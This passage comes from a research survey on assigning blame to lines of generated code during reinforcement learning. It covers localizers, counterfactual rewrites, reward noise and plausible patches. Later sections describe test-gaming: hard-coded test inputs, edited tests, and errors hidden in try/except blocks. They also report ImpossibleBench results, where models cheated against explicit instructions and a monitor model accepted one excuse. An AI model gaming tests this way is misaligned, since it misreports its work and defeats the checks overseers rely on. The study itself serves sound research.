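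Pearson and colleagues' comparison of localizers showed that good results on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Mahmud found a similar difference for language models. On the same 42 circuit designs, 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). The real bugs came from language models' attempts to write the designs. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to notice, while a model's own mistake is in code it generated to look right. The models only had to say whether a bug was present, so the difference might be larger or smaller for locating one.

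Models can also do better on natural faults than on planted ones. In *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark of faults in data pipelines, GPT-5 identified the root cause of 43% of planted faults and 70% of natural ones. However, there were only ten natural faults, and almost none belonged to the same categories as the planted ones. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, which is mildly encouraging for using planted faults to choose between attributors, though this would happen by chance one time in six.

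A collection of the policy's own failures would be more representative, but it needs checking too. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of faulty and correct designs, most of the faulty ones written by language models. In six pairs, the design labeled faulty was equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed.

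### Rewriting the blamed span

A counterfactual test checks an attribution by replacing the blamed span in the failing program, leaving everything else unchanged, and rerunning the tests. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar test for agents that work in steps. It defines a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several proposed replacements leads to success after the agent redoes the later steps that depend on it.

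If a rewrite passes, a repair is possible at that place, but the fault may still be elsewhere. In the subsequence function, one can leave the wrong operator in L6 and change only L7:

```python
dp[i] = max(dp[i], dp[j] + (nums[i] > nums[j]))
```

Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so L7 no longer extends a subsequence with an equal number. The function is now correct for every input, although L6 has not changed. A rewrite of L8 could also pass all five tests without fixing the bug, by hard-coding a return value of 3 for the input [1, 3, 3, 5] and returning `max(dp)` otherwise.

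If one such success is enough to count a line as responsible, allowing more rewrite attempts will cause more lines to be counted. A fair test must give every candidate the same small number of attempts and prevent the model from changing other code. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of tasks, but only 40% of its edits counted as necessary, even though it was prompted to make minimal changes. The safest method is to request only the replacement text and have a program insert it.

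#### SemLoc

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of check on 809 real bugs from 750 Python projects. Their system, SemLoc, prompts a language model for conditions that should hold at particular points in a function, such as the value of a variable after an assignment. It turns each condition into a runtime check and records which tests violate it. The model then rewrites suspicious code statements one at a time, and SemLoc counts a rewrite as confirmation only if every failing test now passes and no previously passing test fails.

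The runtime checks are unreliable without this last step. Of the checks that failing tests violated, 52% described behaviour that even the corrected program did not have. In the function `heapify`, for example, where a division should have rounded down, nine failing tests violated a correct check and 17 violated a wrong one. The wrong check still led the model to rewrite the faulty line, and all the tests then passed.

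Across four language models, tests confirmed 68.4% of SemLoc's first answers, and 93.6% of the confirmed answers were correct. Overall, SemLoc ranked the faulty line first for 81.4% of the bugs, about the same as a model that received the same code and test results but ran nothing (82.0%). The rewrites are therefore useful for showing which answers to trust.

Rewriting suspect lines and rerunning the tests can also correct an attribution that blames the line where a program crashed instead of the line that caused the crash. In one bug, a condition on the second line let execution continue when an object was missing, and the program crashed on the fifth line. GPT-5.5 blamed the fifth line first. Rewriting that line made four passing tests fail, while rewriting the condition made every test pass.

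When the model's first choice was the faulty line, the rewrite passed in 76.9% of cases. When it was a correct line, the rewrite passed in 19.9%. More than half of these false confirmations were within one line of the fault, like the repair of L7 above. Applying the two rates to the attributor from the earlier calculation gives a comparison of the checks:

| Check | Result | How often | Attributor right |
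|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67% |
| Localizer, independent errors | agrees | 19.5% | 86% |
| | disagrees | 80.5% | 62% |
| Localizer, half of joint errors shared | agrees | 29.1% | 58% |
| | disagrees | 70.9% | 71% |
| Rewrite of the blamed span | passes | 58.1% | 89% |
| | fails | 41.9% | 37% |

A passing rewrite is slightly better evidence than independent agreement and occurs three times as often. The larger difference is that a failed rewrite lowers confidence to 37%, which would justify dropping the localized update.

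The rewrite also needs far fewer test runs than mutation analysis. In the earlier example, mutation analysis of six failing samples needed 6,000 runs. Rewriting each sample once would need 120, plus six calls to a language model.

Samples from a model in training would probably give less clear results. Yang and colleagues chose bugs in a single expression whose correct behaviour could be inferred from the code, so replacing one statement was usually enough to fix them. A sample with the wrong algorithm can't be fixed that way, and the rewrite would fail whichever statement the attributor selected. Their tests were also fairly thorough, at about 20 per function, and weaker suites would let more wrong rewrites pass.

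The advantage of the check may shrink as models improve. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, stated confidence was about as informative as the rewrites. When the model stated a confidence of at least 0.9, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.7% for confirmed answers. Low confidence flagged 60% of its wrong answers, while a missing confirmation flagged 44%.

#### Replaying a longer run

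When an agent takes many steps, changing one also changes what follows, so the test has to rerun the rest. BoostAPR's analysis rejects exact counterfactuals because they take too much computation, but five of its six authors later used a limited version for training in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026). The method returns to as many as four points in a run, tries a different action at each, and lets the agent continue. The difference between the original and new final rewards becomes the original action's advantage.

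With equal training time, this method solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, and GRPO solved 36.7%. This method took 321 GPU-hours to process the same number of original runs that GRPO processed in 188.

A replay can improve training without reliably showing whether a particular step caused the outcome. The new continuation may succeed because of a later choice rather than the changed action, and one pair of runs cannot distinguish the two. This noise averages out over thousands of updates, but checking one attribution requires a reliable result for a single run. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, studied 499 runs in which an agent searched for the files relevant to a software issue. The effects of individual steps were too weak to locate with a feasible number of replays. Language models that judged the runs also assigned blame differently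 when they could see the later steps. He and colleagues add that agreement among human annotators does not show that a step caused the outcome, which also limits what BoostAPR's manual audit can establish.

Some counterfactual methods avoid running tests. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masks a span and measures how much this reduces a model's probability of the answer. These weights gave no consistent benefit for code. The pass rate after 100 training steps was 52.4%, compared with 51.9% for uniform weights. The paper's explanation is that a correct program depends on many parts at once, so no single span stands out. It also selected spans by looking for arithmetic rather than loops or conditions. Even with better spans, masking would measure how important code is, and a correct line can be as important as a faulty one.

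### Programs that pass every test

All of these checks on generated programs require a failing test. If every test passes, the number of failing tests $F$ is zero. Ochiai, Metallaxis and MUSE all divide by $F$, so their scores are undefined. Predicate switching has no failing run to correct, and there is no failing test for a rewrite to make pass.

This leaves the attributor unchecked when a program passes by exploiting its tests. Suppose the model leaves the wrong operator in L6 and adds two lines at the top of the subsequence function:

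```python
if nums == [1, 3, 3, 5]:
    return 3
```

All five tests now pass, and the program receives the full reward. BoostAPR's labelling rule would mark every edited span of such a patch as good. Deleting the special case would make the fifth test fail again, so a counterfactual test would attribute the reward to these two lines. That attribution is correct, but the reward itself is mistaken, and no method of dividing it can fix that.

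An additional test would show that the program is wrong, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal the cheating. On [2, 2], the function returns 2 instead of 1, which gives the localizer a failing run. Only a passing test executes `return 3`, so that line has an Ochiai score of 0, and the localizer points to the loop instead. It might find the original bug there, but it would miss the code that hid the bug.

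How often faulty programs pass depends on the tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* estimates that its tests wrongly accept a patch 1.85% of the time. Weaker suites, such as Jha's public tests, accept many faulty programs.

A language model can review a program without a failing test. In Mahmud's experiment, the 12 reviewers ran no tests and accepted only 59 of 1,368 faulty designs, but they also rejected 325 of 1,368 correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, among the best, rejected fewer than 2% of the correct designs. When reviewers detected a bug, 94% of their explanations identified the real defect. Such a reviewer could check the credit given to a special case like the one above, but its verdict would be another learned judgement, and the existing tests could not settle a disagreement between it and the attributor.

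## What wrong blame does to the training update

Even a careful check misses some wrong attributions, so some updates will penalize correct code. GRPO also does this routinely, and models trained with it still learn. The harm depends on whether the wrong penalties average out over many samples.

### Noise and bias

GRPO's penalties on correct code average out because programs with a correct version of a line pass more often than programs with a wrong version, so the average update to each token points towards a higher pass rate. Individual updates are noisy but unbiased, apart from the effects of dividing by the standard deviation and limiting the step size.

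Token weights can remove some of that noise. If a token's weight depends only on the prompt and the text before it, the weight changes the size of the token's average update but not its direction. An attributor's weights depend on more than that, because it reads the whole program and may also be given the test results. It can weight correct and incorrect versions of the same line differently, which biases the update.

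A pilot experiment in mathematics shows how much this can matter. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and reached 40.8% accuracy. When the reward was instead a separate learned model's score for each step, accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding the reward for a correct final answer did not help (4.0%). But when the same learned model was used only to compute a baseline from the text so far, accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of GRPO's.

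### BoostAPR's argument for lower variance

The argument for concentrating the update is that it reduces variance. *BoostAPR* assumes that the gradients of individual tokens are bounded and roughly independent, so the variance of the uniform estimate grows in proportion to $T$, the number of tokens. If only $k$ tokens affect the outcome and an allocator puts all the reward on those, the variance grows in proportion to $k$ instead, a reduction by a factor of $T/k$. But BoostAPR's shares add up to 1, so concentrating them also makes the update to each chosen token larger. $T/k$ is therefore best read as a reduction in noise relative to the signal.

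To say which tokens matter, *BoostAPR* defines the causal attribution of token $t$ as

$$\text{CA}_t(y) = R(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x, y_{<t}, y'_t, y_{>t})\big]$$

A token's causal attribution is the actual reward minus the average reward after redrawing that token from the model and keeping the rest of the program. Suppose that, at the operator in L6 of the subsequence function, the model writes `>` 75% of the time, and that `>` passes while every alternative fails. The average reward is then 0.75, and a program with `>=` earns 0, so the causal attribution of `>=` is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. According to *BoostAPR*, the best allocation is proportional to the absolute value of this number.

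Under this definition, every occurrence of a name like `dp` can have a high causal attribution, although any consistent name would have worked. Replacing one occurrence in a correct program usually causes a crash, because the later code still uses `dp`. Zhang's definition of credit avoids this problem by letting the model write a new continuation.

BoostAPR's attributor only approximates causal attribution, and the variance argument assumes that it picks the right tokens. If it instead picks $k$ tokens that did not cause the outcome, the variance bound is the same, but the update loses the learning signal.

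*BoostAPR* reports that the attributor raised the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio from 1.42 to 1.83. This shows that the updates became more consistent, which would also happen if the attributor made the same mistake every time. More encouragingly, training reached a 38.3% success rate around step 200 with the attributor, compared with step 300 without it.

### A program with two choices

A simplified example can show when wrong blame does harm. Suppose the language model makes only two choices in the subsequence function. It gets the comparison in L6 right 40% of the time and the `dp` update in L7 right 95% of the time. The choices are independent, and the program passes only if both are right, so the pass rate is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. With that as the baseline, a pass has an advantage of +0.62 and a failure has an advantage of −0.38.

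| L6 | L7 | Probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.38 | +0.62 |
| wrong | right | 0.57 | −0.38 |
| right | wrong | 0.02 | −0.38 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.03 | −0.38 |

When the program passes, each line gets half the credit, or +0.31. When it fails, the attributor decides which line takes the −0.38.

Let $q$ be the probability that the model writes the right version of L7. The model's preference for that version, on the logit scale, is the logit of $q$. With respect to this preference, the gradient of the log-probability of the version the model writes is $1-q$ if that version is right and $-q$ if it is wrong. Here $q = 0.95$, so the gradients are 0.05 and −0.95, and a rare mistake moves the preference much further than another correct line does.

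First suppose that the attributor blames L7 for every failure. The expected gradient for L7 has three parts:

- The program passes: 0.38 × 0.31 × 0.05 = +0.0059
- L7 is right but L6 is wrong: 0.57 × (−0.38) × 0.05 = −0.0108
- L7 is wrong: 0.05 × (−0.38) × (−0.95) = +0.0181

The sum is +0.013, so L7 still improves, even though most of the blame assigned to it belongs to L6. L6 improves more slowly because it is now updated only on passes. Its expected gradient is 0.38 × 0.31 × 0.6 = 0.071, compared with 0.114 if the lines shared every penalty equally.

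If the attributor blames L7 only when L6 alone is wrong, and blames L6 for all other failures, the third part of the sum is zero, because the attributor never blames L7 for an error in L7. The sum is then 0.0059 − 0.0108 = −0.005, so the update makes the model less likely to write L7 correctly.

The same calculation for other rules gives:

| Line that takes the blame | Gradient for L6 | Gradient for L7 |
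|---|---|---|
| Both, equally | 0.114 | 0.0095 |
| The wrong line (shared if both are wrong) | 0.160 | 0.0185 |
| Always L6 | 0.157 | 0.0059 |
| Always L7 | 0.071 | 0.0131 |
| L7 if only L6 is wrong, otherwise L6 | 0.071 | −0.0049 |

The sign of the update depends on which version of L7 has the higher average advantage. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected gradient for a choice between two options as $q(1-q)$ times the difference between their average advantages. Under both of the rules that misplace blame on L7, a right L7 receives an average advantage of 0.4 × 0.31 − 0.6 × 0.38 = −0.104. If the attributor always blames L7, a wrong L7 receives −0.38, so the update favors the right version. If the attributor never blames a wrong L7, the wrong version receives 0, and the update favors it instead.

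A small change in which lines the attributor blames undoes the reversal. If it also blames L7 when both lines are wrong, which happens in only 3% of programs, the gradient for L7 becomes +0.006.

The damage also depends on whether the model can learn L6. If the comparison in L6 is right a fraction $p$ of the time, the last rule lowers $q$, the fraction of the time L7 is right, only while $q$ is above $1/(2-p)$. If the model keeps learning L6 from passes, $p$ rises and so does this limit, so $q$ falls from 95% to about 93% and then recovers. If L6 is too hard for the model to learn, $p$ stays at 0.4 and $q$ falls to 62.5%, which lowers the pass rate from 38% to 25%.

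#### What a single group shows

The average of +0.013 for the rule that always blames L7 depends on the rare samples in which L7 is wrong. In 66% of groups of eight programs, every L7 is right. If such a group contains both passes and failures, the penalties on L7 are twice its rewards, and the update makes the correct line less likely. Uniform weights have no effect on L7 in these groups because the advantages sum to zero.

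*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes that this cancellation is how GRPO assigns credit to tokens without an attributor. Its evidence is that successful and failed outputs contain very similar proportions of tokens that an update makes more likely, despite their opposite advantages. Weighting tokens only in failing programs breaks the cancellation. In the earlier group of six passing and two failing programs, the advantages on a shared line such as L4 cancel. If the attributor puts all the blame in both failing programs on L4, which has 10 of each program's 100 tokens, the advantages on each L4 token sum to 6 × 0.25 − 2 × 7.5 = −13.5 across the group.

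### Wasted and reversed signal

Misplaced blame wastes signal when it falls on a line regardless of what caused the failure. Coverage assigns blame this way on the two lines of the example. When L7 is faulty because it omits the `+ 1`, Ochiai scores L7 at 1.00 and L6 at 0.82, and L7 still ranks first when L6 is the faulty line. Putting the whole penalty on the top-ranked line would slow learning on L6 without making the model unlearn L7.

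If a line is blamed mainly when it is not at fault, the training signal is reversed. BoostAPR's formula comes close to this when a patch's overall score is negative, because the edit that looks best takes most of the penalty.

Choosing between the two lines at random gives each the same expected gradient as sharing the blame, with more noise. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a formula that extends this to any number of tokens. If token $t$ has weight $w_t$ and gradient $g_t$, and bars denote averages over the output, then

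$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t w_t\, g_t = \bar{w}\,\bar{g} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (w_t - \bar{w})(g_t - \bar{g})$$

The first term scales the update for the whole output. The second depends on which tokens have the high weights. Shuffling the weights at random makes the second term zero on average, leaving only the uniform update.

This fits the published ablations fairly well. Kumar and colleagues found that random blocks in EGCA did about as well as uniform weights. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) weights tokens by the model's confidence, and reversing those weights also gave results close to plain GRPO on logic puzzles. Reversing the weights changes the sign of the second term, so it should have done harm if the original weights had helped by identifying the right tokens. The original gain may therefore have come from steadier training.

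Two other ablations look more like reversal. Text2Grad without reasoning ended up performing worse than the untrained model, and diagnostic weighting did worse when it penalized diagnosed code even in good programs. Neither experiment measured how often the blamed code was correct.

Many methods use the test results to determine whether an output's tokens become more or less likely, and use the token-level evidence only to determine by how much. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives a reason for this. It measured how each token's probability changed when the model had privileged information, and even the largest changes did not reliably indicate whether a token deserved reward or penalty. Keeping the sign of the test result is a sensible precaution, but it does not rule out reversal. In the two-choice model, L7 still gets worse under the last rule even though all the weights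 are non-negative.

The two-choice model also gives a rough accuracy requirement. Suppose that when exactly one line is wrong, the attributor finds it with probability $c$, and that when both are wrong, it blames L6. The expected gradient for L7 is then 0.0475 × (0.38$c$ − 0.104), which is negative if $c$ is below 27%. At the 67% assumed for the attributor earlier, the policy learns L6 16% faster than with uniform weights and L7 25% more slowly. This is a good trade because L6 causes most of the failures. A program with many lines would have a different threshold, and we would still need to know how often the attributor blames each line when that line is right and when it is wrong, which average accuracy doesn't show.

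### How much error training tolerates

The most controlled experiments on noise corrupt the reward for the whole program instead of the blame for a line. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed some of the pass and fail results. Their analysis predicts that the direction of learning depends on

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

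where TPR is the share of correct programs that receive the reward and FPR is the share of incorrect programs that do. Learning should slow down as $J$ falls towards zero and go backwards below it. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. After two passes through the training data, the averages over five runs were:

| $J$ | Incorrect programs rewarded | Correct programs not rewarded | Problems solved |
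|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model still improved when 70% of its correct programs went unrewarded, but it lost nearly all of its ability when the reward was slightly misleading. Outputs that grew past the length limit also received no reward, which may have contributed to the collapse. In Rad and colleagues' theory, noise with a positive $J$ only delays the final result, but the runs were too short to test this.

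Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance with Qwen3 8B on MBPP. They inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen share of the groups. Without noise, the trained model's programs passed 89.0% of the validation tests on average. Inverting up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than a point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. At 40%, the best score in each run was 8 points lower than without noise, and at 50% it was 30 points lower. There were only 90 validation problems, and the confidence intervals include losses of a few points even at the low rates.

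Inverting a whole group is a mild error because it reverses every advantage in the group, and those reversals cancel against other groups. At 30% noise, 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of the original signal remains, still in the right direction. Errors in individual programs also change the comparisons within a group. At 10% noise, the final score was 88.3% with inverted groups, 86.3% with inverted programs and 85.2% with individually inverted test results. An attributor makes its mistakes program by program, so the lower figures are probably the better guide, though they come from only two training runs each.

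#### Errors that repeat

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors could average out. A learned attributor is more likely to repeat the same mistake on similar code. When a 4-billion-parameter model judged the tests instead of running them, the best score was only 70.4%. It later fell to 65.2% while the scores the judge gave kept rising.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies training in which a problem keeps the same wrong reference answer. In mathematics, accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. The wrong answers came from the model being trained, so it could easily earn rewards by repeating its own mistakes. An attributor built on a similar model might also reinforce mistakes that both models make.

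Zhu and Kang also corrected 600 human-written examples for a database query task, 62% of which contained errors. Five models had 5–12% lower accuracy when trained on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones. On mathematics data with half the answers wrong, algorithms meant to compensate for noise did no better than GRPO. They argue that some earlier reports of robustness to noise resulted from faulty data, because at least 16% of the answers labeled wrong in one widely used set were correct.

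#### Noise in the credit for each step

In their main experiments, Singh and colleagues cut each solution at five points, let the model continue from each one, and credit each segment with the change in the estimated success rate from its start to its end. With a single continuation per cut, that estimate can only be 0 or 1. Training on these crude estimates was still about as efficient per update as training on estimates from four continuations, and roughly 1.6 times as efficient as GRPO. Training therefore tolerates a lot of random error in step-level credit if the estimates are right on average.

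Giving the credit too much weight does more harm. In a separate study, adding this credit with a low weight left accuracy within 3 points of GRPO's, while a weight of 5 lowered it by 12.4 points. The credit still pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, but accuracy fell from 25% to 12% as the model drifted far from its starting point. BoostAPR shows a milder version of this pattern, with the success rate falling by 1.3 points when its shares were more concentrated than the default. That is a difference of six or seven problems, which could be chance.

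No published experiment appears to have moved a controlled share of the blame from faulty lines of code to correct ones. Such an experiment could plant known faults, misdirect the blame in 10%, 20% or 40% of the failing programs, and compare errors that fall on random lines with errors that always fall on the same kind of correct line. Under the two-choice model, random errors would mostly slow learning, while consistent ones could make the model being trained worse at code it already writes well.

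## How misplaced blame could teach wrong or deceptive repairs

Suppose L6 of the subsequence function has the wrong comparison operator and the only tests are [] and [1, 3, 3, 5]. An update that blames L3, the line that fills `dp` with ones, makes other versions of that line more likely. One of them fills `dp` with zeros. Every count then starts one too low, but the faulty comparison adds one to the count for [1, 3, 3, 5], so the function returns the correct answer, 3. L1 still handles the empty list, so both tests pass and the program earns the full reward. But it returns 0 for [5] and 2 for [1, 2, 3], instead of 1 and 3.

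Researchers in automated repair call such a change a plausible patch, because it passes every available test whether or not it is correct. This one is a wrong repair. It misses the cause, and two errors happen to cancel. A deceptive repair hides the failure instead:

| Fault | Change that makes the tests pass | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator in L6 | return 3 whenever the input is [1, 3, 3, 5] | [2, 2] still returns 2 |
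| Wrong operator in L6 | edit the test so that it expects 4 | every answer that was wrong before |
| Missing check in L1 | wrap the whole body in `try` and return 0 on any exception | [1, None] returns 0 instead of raising an error |

Catching an error is not deceptive in itself. If L8 caught only the error that an empty list causes and returned 0, the function would be correct. The version in the table also suppresses errors that the caller needs to know about.

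"Deceptive" here describes the code, not the intent behind it. A search program that deletes a failing check has no intent. A language model that writes the same code may have misunderstood the task, picked up a habit that training rewarded, or planned to fool the grader. The patch alone is rarely enough to tell which, so a claim about intent needs other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or a change in its behaviour when no grader is present.

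In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) describe a case that remains unclear even with the model's reasoning. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 to make part of the web framework Django use a new option, `database`, instead of the outdated `db`, but altered a test to require that the old option take precedence when both were present. Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred the old option and explained this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misread the task. Claude Opus 4, which they had asked to look for cheating, accepted the explanation.

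### Plausible patches in automated repair

Plausible patches were a problem well before language models wrote code. GenProg, RSRepair and AE are three early systems that tried many small edits to C programs and kept those that passed the tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, went back over the published patches, which came from a collection of 105 defects:

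| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported fixes did not properly pass the tests. Some test scripts checked only whether the program ended with an exit code of 0, the usual sign of success, and ignored its output. Most of the remaining patches passed by removing or skipping code. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single change of this kind, such as deleting a block of code or returning early from a function. Some patches removed features that users wanted, and others introduced security vulnerabilities.

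Qi and colleagues built Kali, the last system in the table, to test how well deletion alone would work. It can only remove code, force a condition to be true or false, or insert an early return, and it did at least as well as the other three systems. Its patches often pointed to exactly the lines that needed changing, even when the change itself was wrong. Accurate attribution therefore does not rule out plausible but incorrect patches.

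*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how wrong such patches are, using 998 faulty versions of six small programs written by students in a first programming course. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the specification and one generated by a tool from a correct solution. The researchers ran GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) with the instructor's tests, then graded the patches with the generated tests. The median patch from each system passed only 75% of the generated tests. If a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the patch was more likely to break behaviour covered by the generated tests than to fix it.

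The students' own fixes also overfitted to the instructor's tests, to a similar degree. The students saw only how many of those tests their program had passed, so they could not have hard-coded the answers, which shows that this kind of overfitting can happen without any intent to deceive.

Later systems did better, but unevenly. *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2018) collected the published results of 14 repair tools on Defects4J. Across all the tools, 211 of 454 plausible fixes (46%) were also correct, with the share for individual tools ranging from 5% to 84%. Language models also write programs that are plausible but wrong. Of the 488 failing programs that Jha collected, 212 (43%) passed every public test and failed only hidden ones.

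### How much the location matters for a repair

A repair tool can't fix faulty code in place if it never edits that code, as Liu and colleagues point out, so better localization should produce better repairs. It often does for models that write a patch from a prompt. On real security vulnerabilities, *PATCHEVAL* (2025) gave the three best models it tested either no line numbers, the exact faulty lines or inexact ones. The models repaired an average of 54.3 vulnerabilities with the exact lines and 46.3 without line numbers. Inexact lines led to fewer repairs than no line numbers, with an average of 42.7.

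*Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models produced markedly fewer successful repairs on Defects4J when given the top three lines from a coverage-based localizer instead of perfect locations. On PHP programs, however, adding precise line-level locations made four of six models less accurate.

Agents, which can search the code themselves, depend much less on the location they start with. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, gave agents the output of six language-model localizers on SWE-bench Verified and Defects4J. In 17 of 18 combinations of localizer and repair model, the success rate was lower than when the same agents worked unaided. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.45 percentage points to a gain of 0.40. Agents given completely misleading locations often still found the relevant code. Accurate locations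 mainly reduced the tokens used in repair, by up to 39%, while a description of the bug's cause could raise the success rate further.

A model can't discard a bad suggestion during a training update as an agent can, so training is more like the setting in *PATCHEVAL* where models had to work from inexact lines.

Not every location outside the developers' patch is misleading, however, because some of the successful repairs that Shi and colleagues examined were there.

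### Three routes from blame to habit

A single misplaced penalty has little effect. A habit can form when attribution favours the same kind of code in many programs.

#### Blaming the line that raises an error

RLTF's line penalty and the stack-trace labels in *BoostAPR* both put extra blame on code near a crash. A program that suppresses the error and returns a wrong value produces no stack trace, so its penalty stays spread over all its tokens. If two programs fail the same test, the one that crashes therefore gets a larger penalty on the line where the error occurs.

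A small calculation shows what this can do. Suppose a model writes the last line of a function in one of three ways. In 20% of samples the line is correct, in 50% it crashes, and in 30% it catches the error and returns a wrong value, which also fails the test. With the pass rate of 0.2 as the baseline, the correct version has an advantage of +0.8 and the other two have −0.2. If version $k$ has probability $p_k$ and its line receives advantage $a_k$, the expected gradient for the model's preference for it is

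$$g_k = p_k\,(a_k - \bar{a}), \qquad \bar{a} = \sum_j p_j\, a_j$$

Now suppose that the attributor gives the line a weight of 5 whenever it crashes, so that it receives −1.0 instead of −0.2:

| Last line | Probability | Gradient, uniform weights | Gradient, crash blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| Crashes | 50% | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Hides the error, wrong value | 30% | −0.06 | +0.06 |

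The correct version gains more than before, which is the benefit of concentrating the blame. But the version that hides the error now gains too, although it fails its test every time. If a share $c$ of the samples crash and the crashing line has weight $w$, this happens whenever

$$c\,(w-1) > 1$$

With a weight of 5, the silent version becomes more likely as long as more than a quarter of the samples crash. If the tests detect the wrong value, the silent version becomes less likely again once crashes fall below that share, so the habit is temporary. If the tests miss the wrong value, the silent version earns the full reward and nothing makes it less likely again.

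In RLTF's larger model, crashes became rarer while wrong answers became more common. The results fit this pattern but do not establish it, because a model that learned to avoid crashes without learning to solve the task would produce the same numbers even if it suppressed no errors.

#### Crediting every edit in a passing patch

*BoostAPR* labels every edit in a passing patch as good, so an edit that special-cases one test input becomes a positive example for the attributor.

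The way the attributor learns could make this worse. An edit that games the tests appears mostly in passing patches, because it makes them pass. Honest edits appear in both passing and failing patches. The attributor compares spans from the two groups, and if its training pairs are independent draws, the scores that minimize its loss are

$$z(\ell) = \log \frac{P^{+}(\ell)}{P^{-}(\ell)} + \text{constant}$$

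where $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the frequencies of a kind of edit among the positive and negative examples. Suppose that special cases make up 4% of the positive examples and 1% of the negative ones, and that honest edits make up the rest. In a patch with one of each, BoostAPR's formula would then give the special case 94% of the reward. These frequencies are invented, and a real attributor would not fit them exactly. But the calculation shows that even a small number of gaming edits among the positive labels can receive most of the credit.

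The attributor also can't easily detect the problem, because it is not given the tests and so can't identify [1, 3, 3, 5] as a test input. The earlier stage of BoostAPR's training has a similar gap. It fine-tunes the policy on patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping the roughly 35% that pass every test. This filter removes failing patches but not those that pass the tests and introduce subtle bugs, which *BoostAPR* lists among its risks.

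#### Blaming existing lines for missing code

When L1 is missing, L8 crashes on the empty list, and coverage ranks L2, L3, L4 and L8 joint first, although all four are correct. If the seven remaining lines are equally long and these four share the whole penalty, each token in the four lines has a weight of 1.75.

The update therefore makes correct lines less likely, and a model that repairs code would learn to rewrite existing code instead of adding what is missing. Some rewrites are harmless, such as changing L8 to `return max(dp, default=0)`, which handles the empty list correctly. Changing L3 to `dp = [1] * max(n, 1)` also prevents the crash, but the function wrongly returns 1 for an empty list and would still pass a test that checks only for a crash. Because the same correct lines are blamed each time a check is missing, these errors would not average out as random errors do.

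### Test-gaming in trained models

Recent studies show that coding models game their tests, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to. Most of this evidence concerns weak rewards, not misplaced blame.

*ImpossibleBench* measures how often finished models cheat. Zhong and colleagues took 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and changed a test in each so that it contradicted the written task. In one version they altered an expected value, and in another they added an assertion that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the task description and leave the tests alone, so a model that passed had almost certainly violated those instructions.

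GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with an altered value and 54% of those with conflicting assertions. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with conflicting assertions, and o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with an altered value. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The models cheated by editing the tests, hard-coding the expected answers, counting calls so that the same input could give different results, or redefining what "equal" means. GPT-5, for example, wrote a class whose objects compared as equal to any string. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

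Attribution also fails when a test is contradictory, because the fault is in the test and any span the attributor blames in an honest program is wrong. If seven of eight samples are honest and fail while one cheats and passes, the cheating program has an advantage of +0.875 and each honest one has −0.125. Localized credit could then concentrate the reward on the lines that cheat.

#### Learning to cheat during training

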